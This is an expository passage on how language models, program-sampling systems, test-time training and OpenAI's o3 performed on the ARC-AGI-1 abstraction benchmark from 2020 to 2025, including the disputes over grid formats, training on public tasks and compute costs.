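The simplest way to try a language model on ARC is to give it the examples and the test input as text and have it write the output grid. In this setup the model can't run a program, check its answer against the examples or revise it. Chollet said that scores on ARC-AGI-1 took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024). ARC Prize measured 4.5% for Google's Gemini 1.5 on the same semi-private tasks. Claude 3.5 was the exception at 14%, only three points behind Wind's program.

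Studies of public tasks report higher scores, partly because many of those tasks are easier. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tested eight models, writing each grid as rows of digits. The table shows how many tasks each of six of these models solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Weights | Public training set (400 tasks) | Public evaluation set (400 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 1 | 2 |
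| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 7 | 0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 33 billion | 11 | 3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | 18 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 22 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 59 | 15 |

Meta's LLaMA models allow a fairly close test of the scaling claim, because Meta trained them in similar ways at different sizes. A model about ten times as large solved two and a half times as many training tasks, so size clearly helped, but even the larger model solved very few. If each further tenfold increase in size had the same effect, a model a hundred times larger than LLaMA-65B would still solve only about 120 of the 400 easier tasks. This extrapolation is little more than a guess, because it rests on so few solved tasks.

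In *GPT-4 and the ARC Challenge*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a researcher reported that GPT-4 scored 7% on a public test set when the prompt did not explain the task. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* that it solved 81 of the 400 training tasks (20%) when the prompt included two solved puzzles with step-by-step explanations. The public tasks had been online since 2019, so GPT-4 may have been trained on some of them. On ConceptARC, a set of puzzles designed to be easier, GPT-4 did no better than Wind's program on any of the 16 concepts tested.

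GPT-4 and DreamCoder solved similar numbers of training tasks, but mostly different ones. GPT-4 solved only 37% of the tasks DreamCoder solved, while Wind's program solved 94% of them. Combining the systems helped little on the harder evaluation tasks, where a vote among all three solved 161, one more than Wind's program alone.

### Reading a grid as a line of text

The rival explanation for these scores is that the models had trouble reading grids as text. In text, the row of three 6s in Example 3 of the worked puzzle appears as three 6s one after another, but each 2 in the column of three 2s in Example 2 is separated from the next by four other cells and a line break. A model could fail a task about columns because it lost track of which cells are above which, before it got to working out the rule.

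Xu and colleagues tested this on 50 easy tasks, chosen because ARGA had solved them with only 15 operations. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 solved 5 of the tasks when the grids were written as unbroken strings of digits and 12 when they were written as color words separated by commas. Its best result under any notation was 13.

The researchers then took three kinds of puzzle and made a horizontal and a vertical version of each. The rules were the same apart from a quarter turn. They also wrote a new set, 1D-ARC, in which every grid is a single row, so that each object is an unbroken run of text. Finally, they replaced the grids with lists of objects, giving properties such as color, size and position. ARGA produced these lists. GPT-4's results, each out of 50, were:

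| Puzzles | Grids as text | Lists of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Easy ARC tasks | 13 | 23 |
| Fill, horizontal | 46 | 48 |
| Fill, vertical | 1 | 49 |
| Move, horizontal | 12 | 21 |
| Move, vertical | 0 | 20 |
| Pile, horizontal | 32 | 42 |
| Pile, vertical | 0 | 37 |
| Single row: move 1 cell | 33 | 50 |
| Single row: move 3 cells | 12 | 49 |
| Single row: move until touching | 11 | 37 |
| Single row: recolor by size | 14 | 40 |
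| Single row: remove noise | 30 | 50 |

The fall from 46 to 1 on the filling puzzles is strong evidence that format mattered. GPT-4 could evidently apply the rule, since it did so almost every time when the objects lay along a row, and again on the vertical puzzles when it received a list of objects. Its explanations were also correct more often with object lists, for 20 of its 23 right answers on the easy ARC tasks, compared with 3 of 13 with text grids.

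Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's results support the same conclusion. Adding a rotated copy and a transposed copy (with rows and columns exchanged) of each task raised the number of training tasks GPT-4 solved from 59 to 85, and the number of evaluation tasks from 15 to 32. This comparison is less controlled, because GPT-4 also had three guesses instead of one.

But format explains only some of the failures. Reading the single-row puzzles from left to right loses no information, yet GPT-4 correctly moved a block three cells in only 12 of 50 cases. Even with object lists, it failed more than half of the easy ARC tasks, all of which ARGA had solved. Across the whole training set, the lists raised GPT-4's total only from 81 to 97 of 400 tasks.

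A grid can be divided into objects in several ways, and for the lists the researchers used whichever division ARGA had found best for solving that task. Mitchell had argued that choosing the division is inseparable from finding the analogy. If so, GPT-4 received part of the solution in the lists. Xu and colleagues acknowledged this and described the solver as ARGA and the language model together.

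Giving the tasks as images did not help at the time. Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and it solved two of the 50. The low score may reflect errors in reading the images more than poor reasoning, since an ARC answer has to be right in every cell. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) later treated each puzzle as turning one image into another, without using language, and its system solved tasks it had not seen before.

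### Which claims the low scores supported

Of the skeptics' claims, the one about scaling had the strongest support in this period. Language models grew enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but their one-pass scores rose by only about five percentage points. Larger models did score higher, so the evidence suggested that size helped but was not enough.

The hybrid claim had some support too, since hand-written search led the contests for three years. But people wrote the symbols in these systems after studying ARC, and the search did not get much beyond the rules they had foreseen. MindsAI's result in 2023 was an early sign that a neural network with suitable training could also compete.

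The low scores were weaker evidence for the memorization claim than skeptics supposed. To solve a task, a model had to identify the objects, infer the rule and draw the result without a mistake, and failure at any stage gave the same score of zero. Xu and colleagues cited separate research in which language models received human-written descriptions of the rules. The models did better but still failed many tasks, so some of the difficulty came from applying a rule rather than discovering it.

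Skeptics could reply that the trouble with columns was a failure to generalize. Someone who understands how to fill a gap in a row can also fill one in a column, and a system that needs the grid turned on its side has learned something narrower. This objection has some force, but a person who had to solve ARC from one long string of digits, with no paper to redraw the grid on, might also do badly, and nobody would conclude that the person lacked the idea of filling a gap.

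## Sampling programs and training on each puzzle, 2024

In 2024, researchers found two ways to let a language model test its guess about a puzzle's rule before answering. Some had a model write thousands of short programs and kept the ones that reproduced the puzzle's examples. Others trained a network further on each puzzle's examples. Both methods solved more than 50% of hidden tasks, up from a previous best of about a third.

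### Greenblatt's program-writing system

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described his system in June 2024 in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. The system gave GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and as text, with lists of the cells in each shape. GPT-4o then reasoned about the rule and wrote it as a Python program. The prompt included solutions that Greenblatt had worked out by hand.

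For the worked puzzle from the first section, one such program might look like this, leaving out the definitions of the helper functions:

```
def transform(grid):
    small, large = sorted(find_shapes(grid), key=width)
    return draw(large, color=small.color, on=blank(grid))
```

The program sorts the two shapes by width and draws the wider one in the color of the narrower one. The system runs each program on the example inputs and compares the results with the outputs. Four possible programs would fare as follows:

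| Rule in the program | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 3s into 8s, erase the rest | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Recolor the taller shape, erase the other | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Recolor the wider shape, erase the other | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Recolor the shape with more cells, erase the other | Right | Right | Right |

GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle. The system picked the 12 whose outputs came closest to the correct grids and gave GPT-4o those outputs so it could revise the programs. In the worked puzzle, the output for Example 3 would show that the program above had kept the row of 6s instead of the square of 4s. Replacing `width` with `cell_count` would fix it. For most puzzles, GPT-4o wrote about 3,000 revisions. The system then took every program that fit all the examples, ran it on the test input, and submitted the three most common answers.

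Greenblatt's method solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation tasks, or 48% with two guesses instead of three. Without the revisions, it scored 37%. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, so Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% without revisions would take 100,000 programs per puzzle, and that reaching 70% with revisions would take about two million.

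Greenblatt's leaderboard scores of 42% on public tasks and 43% on semi-private tasks came from a cheaper run with 2,048 programs per puzzle. GPT-4o had probably trained on the public tasks, but memorized answers would not explain an equally good score on the semi-private tasks.

Jeremy Berman later built on Greenblatt's approach using the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as he describes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (2024). He reached 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, but still thought language models were bad at reasoning about things outside their training.

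### The dispute over what had solved the puzzles

Chollet had argued that language models don't learn anything while they answer, because their weights are frozen. Greenblatt replied that three statements could not all be true:

1. Solving half of these tasks requires at least a little learning on each one.
2. Choosing among a few thousand programs does not count as learning.
3. Language models never learn while they answer.

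He rejected the third statement. A random set of several thousand Python programs would almost never contain the right one, so GPT-4o must have extracted something about the rule from the examples. One could also reject the first, since the 2020 contestants had together solved nearly half the hidden tasks by brute-force search.

Chollet disagreed about how to describe the system. In remarks a reader quoted under Greenblatt's post, he called a language model combined with a code interpreter "obviously" neurosymbolic, meaning a hybrid of neural networks and symbols. The model supplied intuition about which programs to try, and the interpreter checked them exactly. Chollet had proposed this division of labor in 2017, so the result fits the hybrid claim well. Another reader objected that if running Python is enough to make a system a hybrid, the claim that hybrids are necessary becomes uninteresting.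 Human programmers need Python too. But as noted in a third comment, the claim could still fail if a model received the puzzles and returned the grids itself.

In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024), Knoop objected that the method was brute force and estimated that beating ARC-AGI with it would take more than 100 million programs per task. He said people instead think of a couple of possible solutions and check them in their heads.

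"Brute force" is too strong a term for what GPT-4o did. Wind's 2020 program could choose among some 400 million chains of only four operations, while Greenblatt's system needed a few thousand attempts in a language that can express any rule. A skeptical commenter on Redwood Research's blog said that success with fewer than 500 programs would be more convincing. Greenblatt replied that an updated version scored 36% with about 256, and the commenter said this changed their mind only slightly. Knoop's point about efficiency still holds, since people try far fewer than 256 solutions.

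Some readers credited Greenblatt, who had spent six days on the project, much of it improving the prompts, and he accepted part of the credit. With 1,024 programs per puzzle, his better prompts and grid descriptions raised the score by 5 points, from 25% to 30%, while revision added 13 points.

### Test-time training, step by step

Test-time training is a better test of the hybrid claim, because the network produces the output grid itself, without running a program. The method starts with a language model already trained on many ARC-like puzzles and uses the new puzzle's examples as a tiny training set. MindsAI, the team behind the 2023 record, pioneered it on ARC, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) studied its parts in detail.

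The system doesn't have the answer to the test input, but it does have the answers to the examples, so it can hold one back. Suppose it holds back Example 2 of the worked puzzle. Examples 1 and 3 then form a smaller puzzle, with the input of Example 2 as its test. A network might learn the rule "keep the taller shape", which fits Examples 1 and 3. It would then wrongly keep the column of 2s in Example 2, and training on the known answer could correct the mistake.

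Three small puzzles, one for each example held back, are too few to train on. The system makes more by rotating or mirroring all the grids, swapping colors throughout and reordering the examples. Each altered puzzle still has a consistent rule, because every grid in it changes in the same way. This is Example 2 after a quarter turn clockwise, with 7 in place of 2 and 4 in place of 8:

```
input        output
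. 7 7 7      . . . .
. . . .      . . . .
. 4 . .      . 7 . .
. 4 4 .      . 7 7 .
. 4 . .      . 7 . .
```

There are three choices of example to hold back, two orders for the other two and eight orientations, so the worked puzzle yields 48 small puzzles before any color swaps. Akyürek and colleagues used up to 250 per task. The copies also make accidental features such as height less useful, because a quarter turn makes the taller shape the wider one but doesn't change how many cells a shape has.

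The network then trains on these small puzzles. For each cell of a correct output, it assigns a probability to every color. The training error, or loss, for the grid is:

```
loss = − sum over cells of log(probability of the correct color)
```

If the network gives a cell's correct color a probability of 0.5, that cell adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.11. Each training step changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. Akyürek and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained a small new set of extra weights for each puzzle.

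Finally, the network answers the real test input in several orientations, and the system returns the answers to the original orientation and counts how often each grid appears. Of eight answers, perhaps five show the 5s correctly repainted as 1s, two show the same shape with a cell missing, and one shows the old pair of 1s. The system submits the two most common grids. According to MindsAI, this works because a puzzle has many possible wrong answers but only one right one, so wrong answers seldom match.

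### How much each step contributed

Akyürek and colleagues tested variations of the method on 80 public evaluation tasks, using a network with one billion weights. The full method raised the score from 5% to 29%. The table shows how much each change lowered that final score.

| Change to the method | Fall in tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No rotations, mirror images or color swaps | 55% |
| Training on single input and output pairs instead of small puzzles | 38% |
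| One set of extra weights for all tasks | 24% |
| Training only on the held-back output, not on the other outputs | about 10% |

The altered copies mattered most. Training the network to work out a rule from other examples was also important, and training it on isolated pairs instead gave much worse results. Test-time training and voting raised the score of a network with eight billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400 public evaluation tasks.

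MindsAI measured the same effect on the 100 private tasks. In *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater*, the team reports these scores for three sizes of a model called LongT5:

| Network | Fixed weights | With voting | With test-time training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, about 10% of the practice puzzles | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Medium, all the practice puzzles | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large, about 10% of the practice puzzles | 10 | 18 | 26 |

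The large network beat the medium one when their weights were fixed, despite far less practice, though the medium network won easily with test-time training. Size therefore helped, but it could not replace practice beforehand or adaptation to the puzzle. Akyürek and colleagues likewise found that networks with one billion and three billion weights did equally well after test-time training.

### The leaders of ARC Prize 2024

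The ARC Prize contest of 2024 drew 1,430 teams. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5% on the private set, but did not publish its code and so could not win a prize. MindsAI's paper gives a best score of 58%. First prize went to the ARChitects, a team of three, with 53.5%. Nobody reached the 85% required for the grand prize. The 2025 winner also used test-time training, according to Chollet and colleagues.

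The ARChitects published a version of their system in 2025. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, report how its score on the 400 public evaluation tasks rose as they added each part:

| Parts in use | Score |
|---|---|
| Network with practice on ARC puzzles, fixed weights | 18.3% |
| Test-time training added | 44.5% |
| Answers from 16 altered versions of the puzzle added | 62.5% |
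| Better choice among the answers added | 67.6% |
| Better search for likely answers added | 71.6% |

To choose among the answers, the system calculates the network's probability for each one in 16 altered versions of the puzzle and multiplies the probabilities. Multiplying penalizes an answer that is probable in some versions but very improbable in others. Suppose answer A has a probability of 0.9 in one version and 0.01 in another, while answer B has 0.3 in both. A has the higher average, 0.455 to 0.3, but B has the higher product, 0.09 to 0.009. With the final search method, multiplying scored 71.6% and averaging 66.6%.

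The search for likely answers builds each grid cell by cell and drops any grid whose overall probability falls below 9%. The team also replaced the model's vocabulary of more than 120,000 text fragments with 64 symbols, so each cell is always one symbol. This avoids some of the reading problems that GPT-4 had. Answering cost about two cents per task, not counting the earlier training.

### Writing a program or predicting the grid

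The rival methods usually differed in their models and training data, which made them hard to compare. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) removed those differences in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*. They wrote 100 Python programs by hand that each solved a training task and generated new inputs for it. Language models then recombined these programs to make 100,000 new puzzles. They trained one model to write a program and another to predict the output grid, starting both from the same network and training them on the same puzzles.

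The two models solved mostly different public evaluation tasks. The pattern held when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points. Program writers tended to solve the same tasks as other program writers, and grid predictors the same tasks as other grid predictors. Programs were better at counting and at combining several ideas, while direct prediction was better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

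In a larger experiment, the model that wrote programs solved 38% of the tasks with 20,000 attempts per task, and the model that predicted grids solved 43% with test-time training. A combined system used a program if one fit all the examples and otherwise used the predicted grid. It scored 56.75%, close to the 60.2% that people averaged in a separate study. About 9% of the programs that fit all the examples still gave a wrong test answer.

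Li and colleagues concluded that neither method was sufficient and that future systems should interweave them. Their results were good evidence for combining the methods, but later results weakened that evidence by showing that much of the apparent need for programs had come from a weak grid predictor. Li and colleagues' grid predictor had solved only 42.2% of the tasks that the program writer solved. That share rose to 73.5% when Akyürek and colleagues applied their own version of test-time training to the same predictor.

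Adding the program writer still raised the score from 53.0% to 62.8% (the paper's text gives 61.9%). But the ARChitects' published system reached 71.6% on the same public tasks without writing any programs. It searched among possible answers rather than explicit rules.

### Two readings of the same results

The leading scores from ARC Prize's 2024 results were:

| System | Method | Hidden tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
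|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | Test-time training | 55.5% (private) | Not listed |
| Berman | Program writing | 53.6% (semi-private) | 58.5% |
| The ARChitects | Test-time training | 53.5% (private) | 71.6% (published version) |
| Akyürek, Li and colleagues | Both | 47.5% (semi-private) | 62.8% |
| Greenblatt | Program writing | 43% (semi-private) | 42% |
| GPT-4o | Answer in one pass | 5% (semi-private) | 9% |

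Skeptics saw these results as support for the scaling claim. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet later described 2024 as the year research turned to "test-time adaptation", his term for methods that let a system change itself to suit a new problem. He contrasted this with GPT-4.5, a much larger model that still scored only about 10%. MindsAI concluded instead that deep learning had always consisted of a network and a procedure for adjusting its weights, and that developers had been switching off the procedure just when a new puzzle arrived. On this view, test-time training showed that deep learning could do what critics had said it couldn't.

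The two readings are compatible on scaling. Networks with fixed weights had improved slowly as they grew larger, and a change of method brought much bigger gains, as the scaling claim predicts.

In October 2024, Chollet said that language models could not adapt to even slight novelty and called this an intrinsic limitation of "curve-fitting", and so of all deep learning. Test-time training is also curve-fitting, yet it solved more than half of the private tasks. In June, Chollet had made an exception for models that keep learning while they work, which covers test-time training. With that exception, his criticism applies only to networks with frozen weights, not to deep learning in general.

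How far these results weaken the memorization claim depends on how new the hidden tasks were to the networks. MindsAI needed extensive training on ARC-like puzzles to get its best score, and Li and colleagues generated 400,000 puzzles for their largest experiment. They argued that the real training data was the 160 programs they had by then written by hand, but the network still trained on all 400,000 puzzles. The combined system of Akyürek, Li and colleagues scored 62.8% on public tasks but 47.5% on semi-private ones, and Akyürek's team suggested that the semi-private tasks differed more from the training puzzles. For their published version, the ARChitects trained only on new variations of the 400 public training tasks, to avoid training on the ideas in the evaluation tasks. Their score of 71.6% is therefore stronger evidence that a network can learn an unfamiliar rule from a few examples,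 although it comes from public tasks that might have been in the original language model's training data.

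## Reasoning models at high compute: o3 in December 2024

In early December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the foundation's report on that year's contest, described ARC-AGI-1 as undefeated "by a considerable margin". The $600,000 grand prize was still unclaimed, which the report cited as strong evidence that no solution existed yet. On December 20, OpenAI and ARC Prize announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% on the semi-private tasks, above the 85% required for the grand prize. The preview could not win the prize because it ran on OpenAI's computers and its code was secret.

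### How a reasoning model answers

o3 is a reasoning model. Its developer starts with an ordinary language model and trains it further by reinforcement learning, typically on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math questions with known results or programming exercises with tests. The model writes out an attempt, software checks the result, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. Over many problems, the model learns to write long chains of thought in which it tries ideas, finds mistakes and starts again.

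In the worked puzzle from the first section, a model answering in one pass must produce the first cell of the output grid right after reading the test input. A reasoning model can first write that the taller shape seems to survive, check that rule against Example 2, find that it fails, and try counting cells instead. Everything it has written influences what it writes next, so the text works like scratch paper.

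OpenAI published few details of its method. ARC Prize guessed that human experts had labeled some of the reasoning steps, but such labels are evidently not essential. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without them, and it scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's first reasoning models did better, with 21% for o1-preview and 32% for o1 at a high setting, according to a list by Knoop reproduced in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024).

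A developer can also run the model many times on the same question and submit the most common answer. Suppose the right grid appears in 30% of a model's attempts and the most common wrong grid in 20%. In six attempts, the expected counts are 1.8 and 1.2, so the wrong grid can easily come out ahead by chance. In 1,024 attempts, they are about 307 and 205, and a reversal is very unlikely. But if the wrong grid is more common, extra attempts make the error more certain, so voting can't help a model that hardly ever finds the right answer.

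### The December test

ARC Prize ran the o3 preview with 6 attempts per task and again with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation. The prompt was a short instruction to find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid.

| | 6 attempts per task | 1,024 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private set (100 tasks) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation set (400 tasks) | 82.8% | 91.5% |
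| Tokens written, semi-private set | about 33 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per attempt | about 55,000 | about 55,000 |
| First estimate of cost per semi-private task | $20 | $3,460 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The 33 million figure is 5.7 billion divided by 172.

With only 100 tasks, the margin of error is about eight percentage points for the lower semi-private score and six or seven for the higher one, both small compared with the gap between o3's scores and GPT-4o's 5%. The extra computation had a smaller effect. Using 172 times as much, which is between seven and eight doublings, added about 1.6 points per doubling on the semi-private tasks. Greenblatt's program-writing system had gained about three points per doubling, though from a lower starting score, where gains are easier.

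The costs were estimates too, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) gives $346,000 for the larger semi-private run. That is close to the $342,000 that 5.7 billion tokens would cost at $60 per million, the price of OpenAI's earlier model o1. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reports $6,677 for the smaller run on the 400 public tasks. Multiplying that by 172 gives about $1.15 million for the larger run.

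In April 2025 the foundation raised its estimate for the larger run roughly tenfold, to about $30,000 per task (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*). Knoop explained that the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, now looked like a better guide to o3's cost. This casts doubt on the claim that the smaller run, which scored 75.7%, stayed within the leaderboard's limit of $10,000 for the semi-private and public tasks together. The first estimate for that run was $8,689 for both sets. If its cost was also ten times higher, the semi-private tasks alone cost about $20,000. None of these figures shows what OpenAI spent on computing.

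With 1,024 attempts per task, the preview still failed 34 of the 400 public tasks. ARC Prize noted that some of these were very easy for people. Mikel Bober-Irizar, who had earlier tested GPT-4 on ARC, reviewed the failures and found several where o3 clearly had the right idea but returned a grid of the wrong size or left out a row. In a few others, it failed to recognize an object whose cells were spread over several lines of text.

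### The dispute over training on ARC tasks

ARC Prize labeled the model "tuned" in its graph of the results. According to a note, OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training.

In *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread*, Marcus accepted that training o3 on ARC puzzles was within the rules. But he objected that OpenAI's video gave viewers the impression that the model had seen only a few sample items before the test, as a person would, rather than hundreds of practice puzzles. He also objected that the published graphs made the jump look bigger by leaving out competing work, such as the MIT system of Akyürek and colleagues. He wrote that the most useful experiment would have been to test the same model without the ARC training, and Chollet publicly agreed.

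Rhythm Garg of OpenAI answered that the ARC tasks were a "tiny fraction" of the training data, that the company did no extra tuning of the final model for ARC, and that the team had not been thinking about ARC while training it. The blog post *o3 oh my*, which collects this and other reactions, argues that o3 deserved credit for using only 300 training tasks and a one-line instruction, since the previous leaders had practiced on far larger sets of artificial puzzles. The post adds that any sensible developer would include good public data in training.

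The dispute matters because the memorization claim is about how far the test tasks are from the training data. Three hundred tasks could teach a model just the format, such as that digits stand for colors, that one rule covers all the examples and that every cell counts, which would hardly threaten the result. They could also teach the kinds of rule that ARC's designers like to use, and a hidden task would then only combine familiar kinds of rule in a new way. *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a LessWrong post, argues that this kind of practice turns ARC into a test of memory, and that nobody should compare o3's score with those of models that did not have it.

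The comparison with GPT-4o is unfair for that reason. But practice on the public tasks can't fully explain the 75.7% score, because the 2024 contestants had the same tasks, usually with many artificial ones added, and their best systems scored about 55% on hidden tasks. Memorized answers are an even less likely explanation. OpenAI trained on the training set but, by its own account, not on the public evaluation tasks, and the preview scored only four to seven points higher on those than on the semi-private ones. OpenAI never supplied the missing experiment, which would have shown how much of the score came from general reasoning and how much from familiarity with ARC.

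### The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025

The nearest substitute came four months later, when OpenAI released o3 to the public. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The medium score counts seven tasks as wrong for which the model returned no answer. On the new ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored under 3% at both settings.

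At the high setting, the model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize refused to treat this as a score. Answers that came back sooner were more often correct, and weaker models also tended to fail the missing tasks, so the 37 were easier than the full set. Knoop said the attempt had used up a testing budget of more than $50,000.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize lists several differences:

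- OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on ARC, though some indirect exposure was likely because the tasks are public.
- It had less computation available for each question.
- It could take images as well as text, while the preview was text-only.
- OpenAI had adjusted it for chat and other products.

The same list describes the preview's training data as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could mean many more than 300 tasks. The December statement specified the public training set, so the later wording is probably imprecise, but OpenAI did not publish a list of the tasks it used.

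Marcus, in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, took the lower scores as a reason to distrust the original. He compared 56% for the released model with 61% for the MIT system, "if the measures are the same". They weren't, since the 61% was on public tasks and the MIT system had scored 47.5% on semi-private ones. Another comparison supports his point better. *ARC-AGI-2* reports 56.0% on the semi-private tasks for the ARChitects, whose 2024 contest entry was a far smaller network built only for ARC. A general model that anyone could use had therefore matched the specialists but not beaten them.

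The released o3 scored 53%, down from the preview's 75.7%, but it is misleading to call this a failure to replicate, because nobody had run the same model again. The two versions differed in training, computation and purpose, so the drop can't be divided among those causes. The released o3, which had no direct ARC training, still scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o. Indirect exposure can't account for that gap, because GPT-4o was also trained after the tasks had been online for years. By early 2025, then, a general reasoning model could solve about half of ARC-AGI-1 without special practice. It is unknown what the preview would have scored without direct ARC training.

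### Failures and the size of the grid

Within days of the December announcement, Bober-Irizar published *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* under the name anokas, proposing a different explanation for the jump. The analysis sorted the public tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids. Language models before o3 were already good at the smallest tasks, but most began to fail above about 512 cells, while o3 kept solving tasks up to about 4,096. Most ARC tasks have around 1,000 cells, so a model that passes that point can suddenly solve most of the benchmark.

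Bober-Irizar checked whether larger grids have harder rules, using a separate study in which about ten people had tried each task. People found some tasks much harder than others, but the difficulty did not depend on grid size. o3 did better than the average participant on small tasks and worse on the largest. The participants were paid online workers who may have been in a hurry, so beating their average is a modest standard.

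There was also a direct experiment. Bober-Irizar doubled every row and column, which makes a grid four times as large without changing the picture. The test input of the worked puzzle would become:

```
. . . . . . . . 1 1
. . . . . . . . 1 1
. . 5 5 . . . . 1 1
. . 5 5 . . . . 1 1
. . 5 5 5 5 . . . .
. . 5 5 5 5 . . . .
. . 5 5 . . . . . .
. . 5 5 . . . . . .
```

The example grids of this puzzle have 120 cells in total. Doubling each grid's height and width raises the total to 480, and doubling them again raises it to 1,920, well into the range where models before o3 usually failed. The shape of 5s still has twice as many cells as the shape of 1s, and a person would hardly notice the change.

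The experiment used o1-mini, a small reasoning model, because o3 was not available and o1 was too expensive. Of 57 tasks that ARC Prize had recorded o1-mini as solving, it solved 39 again on the first try, but only 8 of those 39 when they were enlarged. Chance explains some of the loss, since the model had failed 18 of the 57 on a simple retest, but it is unlikely to explain a fall of nearly 80%.

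This fits Xu and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4 could fill gaps in rows but not in columns. So between 2020 and 2024, part of what looked like an inability to learn new rules was trouble reading and writing large grids.

The same finding makes o3's achievement look smaller. Bober-Irizar pointed out that a modest improvement in handling long inputs could raise the score sharply, because so many tasks were only slightly too large for older models. *o3 oh my* also suggests that o3's main advantage may have been its ability to keep track of the whole problem at once, which would not be as big an advance in general ability.

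The title's "not reasoning" is too strong, though, since GPT-4 had failed many easy tasks even when given lists of objects instead of grids. Bober-Irizar also left open whether the defect was in the benchmark or the models.

### Chollet's concession and his conjecture about search

In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". He said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no GPT-family model had managed. His position on what a commercial model could do had changed, since two months earlier he had said that language models could not adapt to even slight novelty. He also insisted that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks, and that ARC had never been a decisive test for AGI.

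Chollet reconciled the two statements by guessing that o3 performs "natural language program search and execution within token space". On this account, a chain of thought is a kind of program written in English. The system searches through many possible chains, and a second model evaluates which ones are worth continuing, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through possible moves in a board game. If so, o3 would be the combination of neural networks and search that Chollet had recommended since 2017, and deep learning alone would not explain its performance.

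Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes Interconnects, thought people were wrong to infer an elaborate search from o3's high cost. At o1's price, about $5,000 per task would buy some 80 million tokens, far more than a model could write in one answer. Spread over 1,024 separate attempts, however, that is about 78,000 tokens each, and ARC Prize's published token count gives a lower figure of about 55,000. A single model could produce that by writing one long text per attempt, with a vote at the end. Lambert added that o3 had followed o1 by only three months, which made a larger version of the same method the simplest explanation.

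Nat McAleese of OpenAI described it the same way, calling o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and saying that o3 came from scaling up that training. Mitchell, in her newsletter post *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, declined to take sides because OpenAI had disclosed so little.

Whether o3 was more than deep learning depends on what "search" means. Chollet guessed that a second model steered the search, and he labeled this as speculation. It was a factual claim that would have been a real finding if confirmed, but the public evidence is mostly against it.

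On a looser reading, a model that writes out and revises its reasoning is already searching through programs, whatever its machinery. That makes o3 a hybrid by definition, but it also means that no reasoning model's performance could count against the hybrid claim, because any network that reasons in words would count as a success for symbols. Chollet's 2017 criticism named reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says o3 learned that way. Moving o3 out of the category he criticized after it succeeded is a redefinition. In his defense, Chollet had exempted models inside a search loop in June 2024, before anyone knew o3's score, though o3 qualifies only if its own writing counts as the loop.

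### Was it brute force?

Pfister and Jud were less impressed. Both worked at Lab42, which had organized the ARCathons with Chollet. They argued that a small, fixed set of operations can express every ARC rule, and that a solver can check any candidate rule against the examples before answering. A system can therefore succeed by trying enormous numbers of combinations of these operations, and they concluded that o3 had done so. Most problems outside ARC don't allow this because a wrong attempt can't simply be undone, as when someone spoils a drink by pressing the wrong buttons on an unfamiliar coffee machine.

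Their description of o3 relies on Chollet's conjecture and fits the test results poorly. The preview scored 75.7% with six attempts per task and only about 12 points more with 1,024. The final step was a vote, which can't pick out a lone correct answer from a thousand wrong ones. However, each attempt ran to about 55,000 tokens, which is enough to test dozens of ideas. OpenAI didn't publish o3's reasoning, so how many ideas it tried is unknown.

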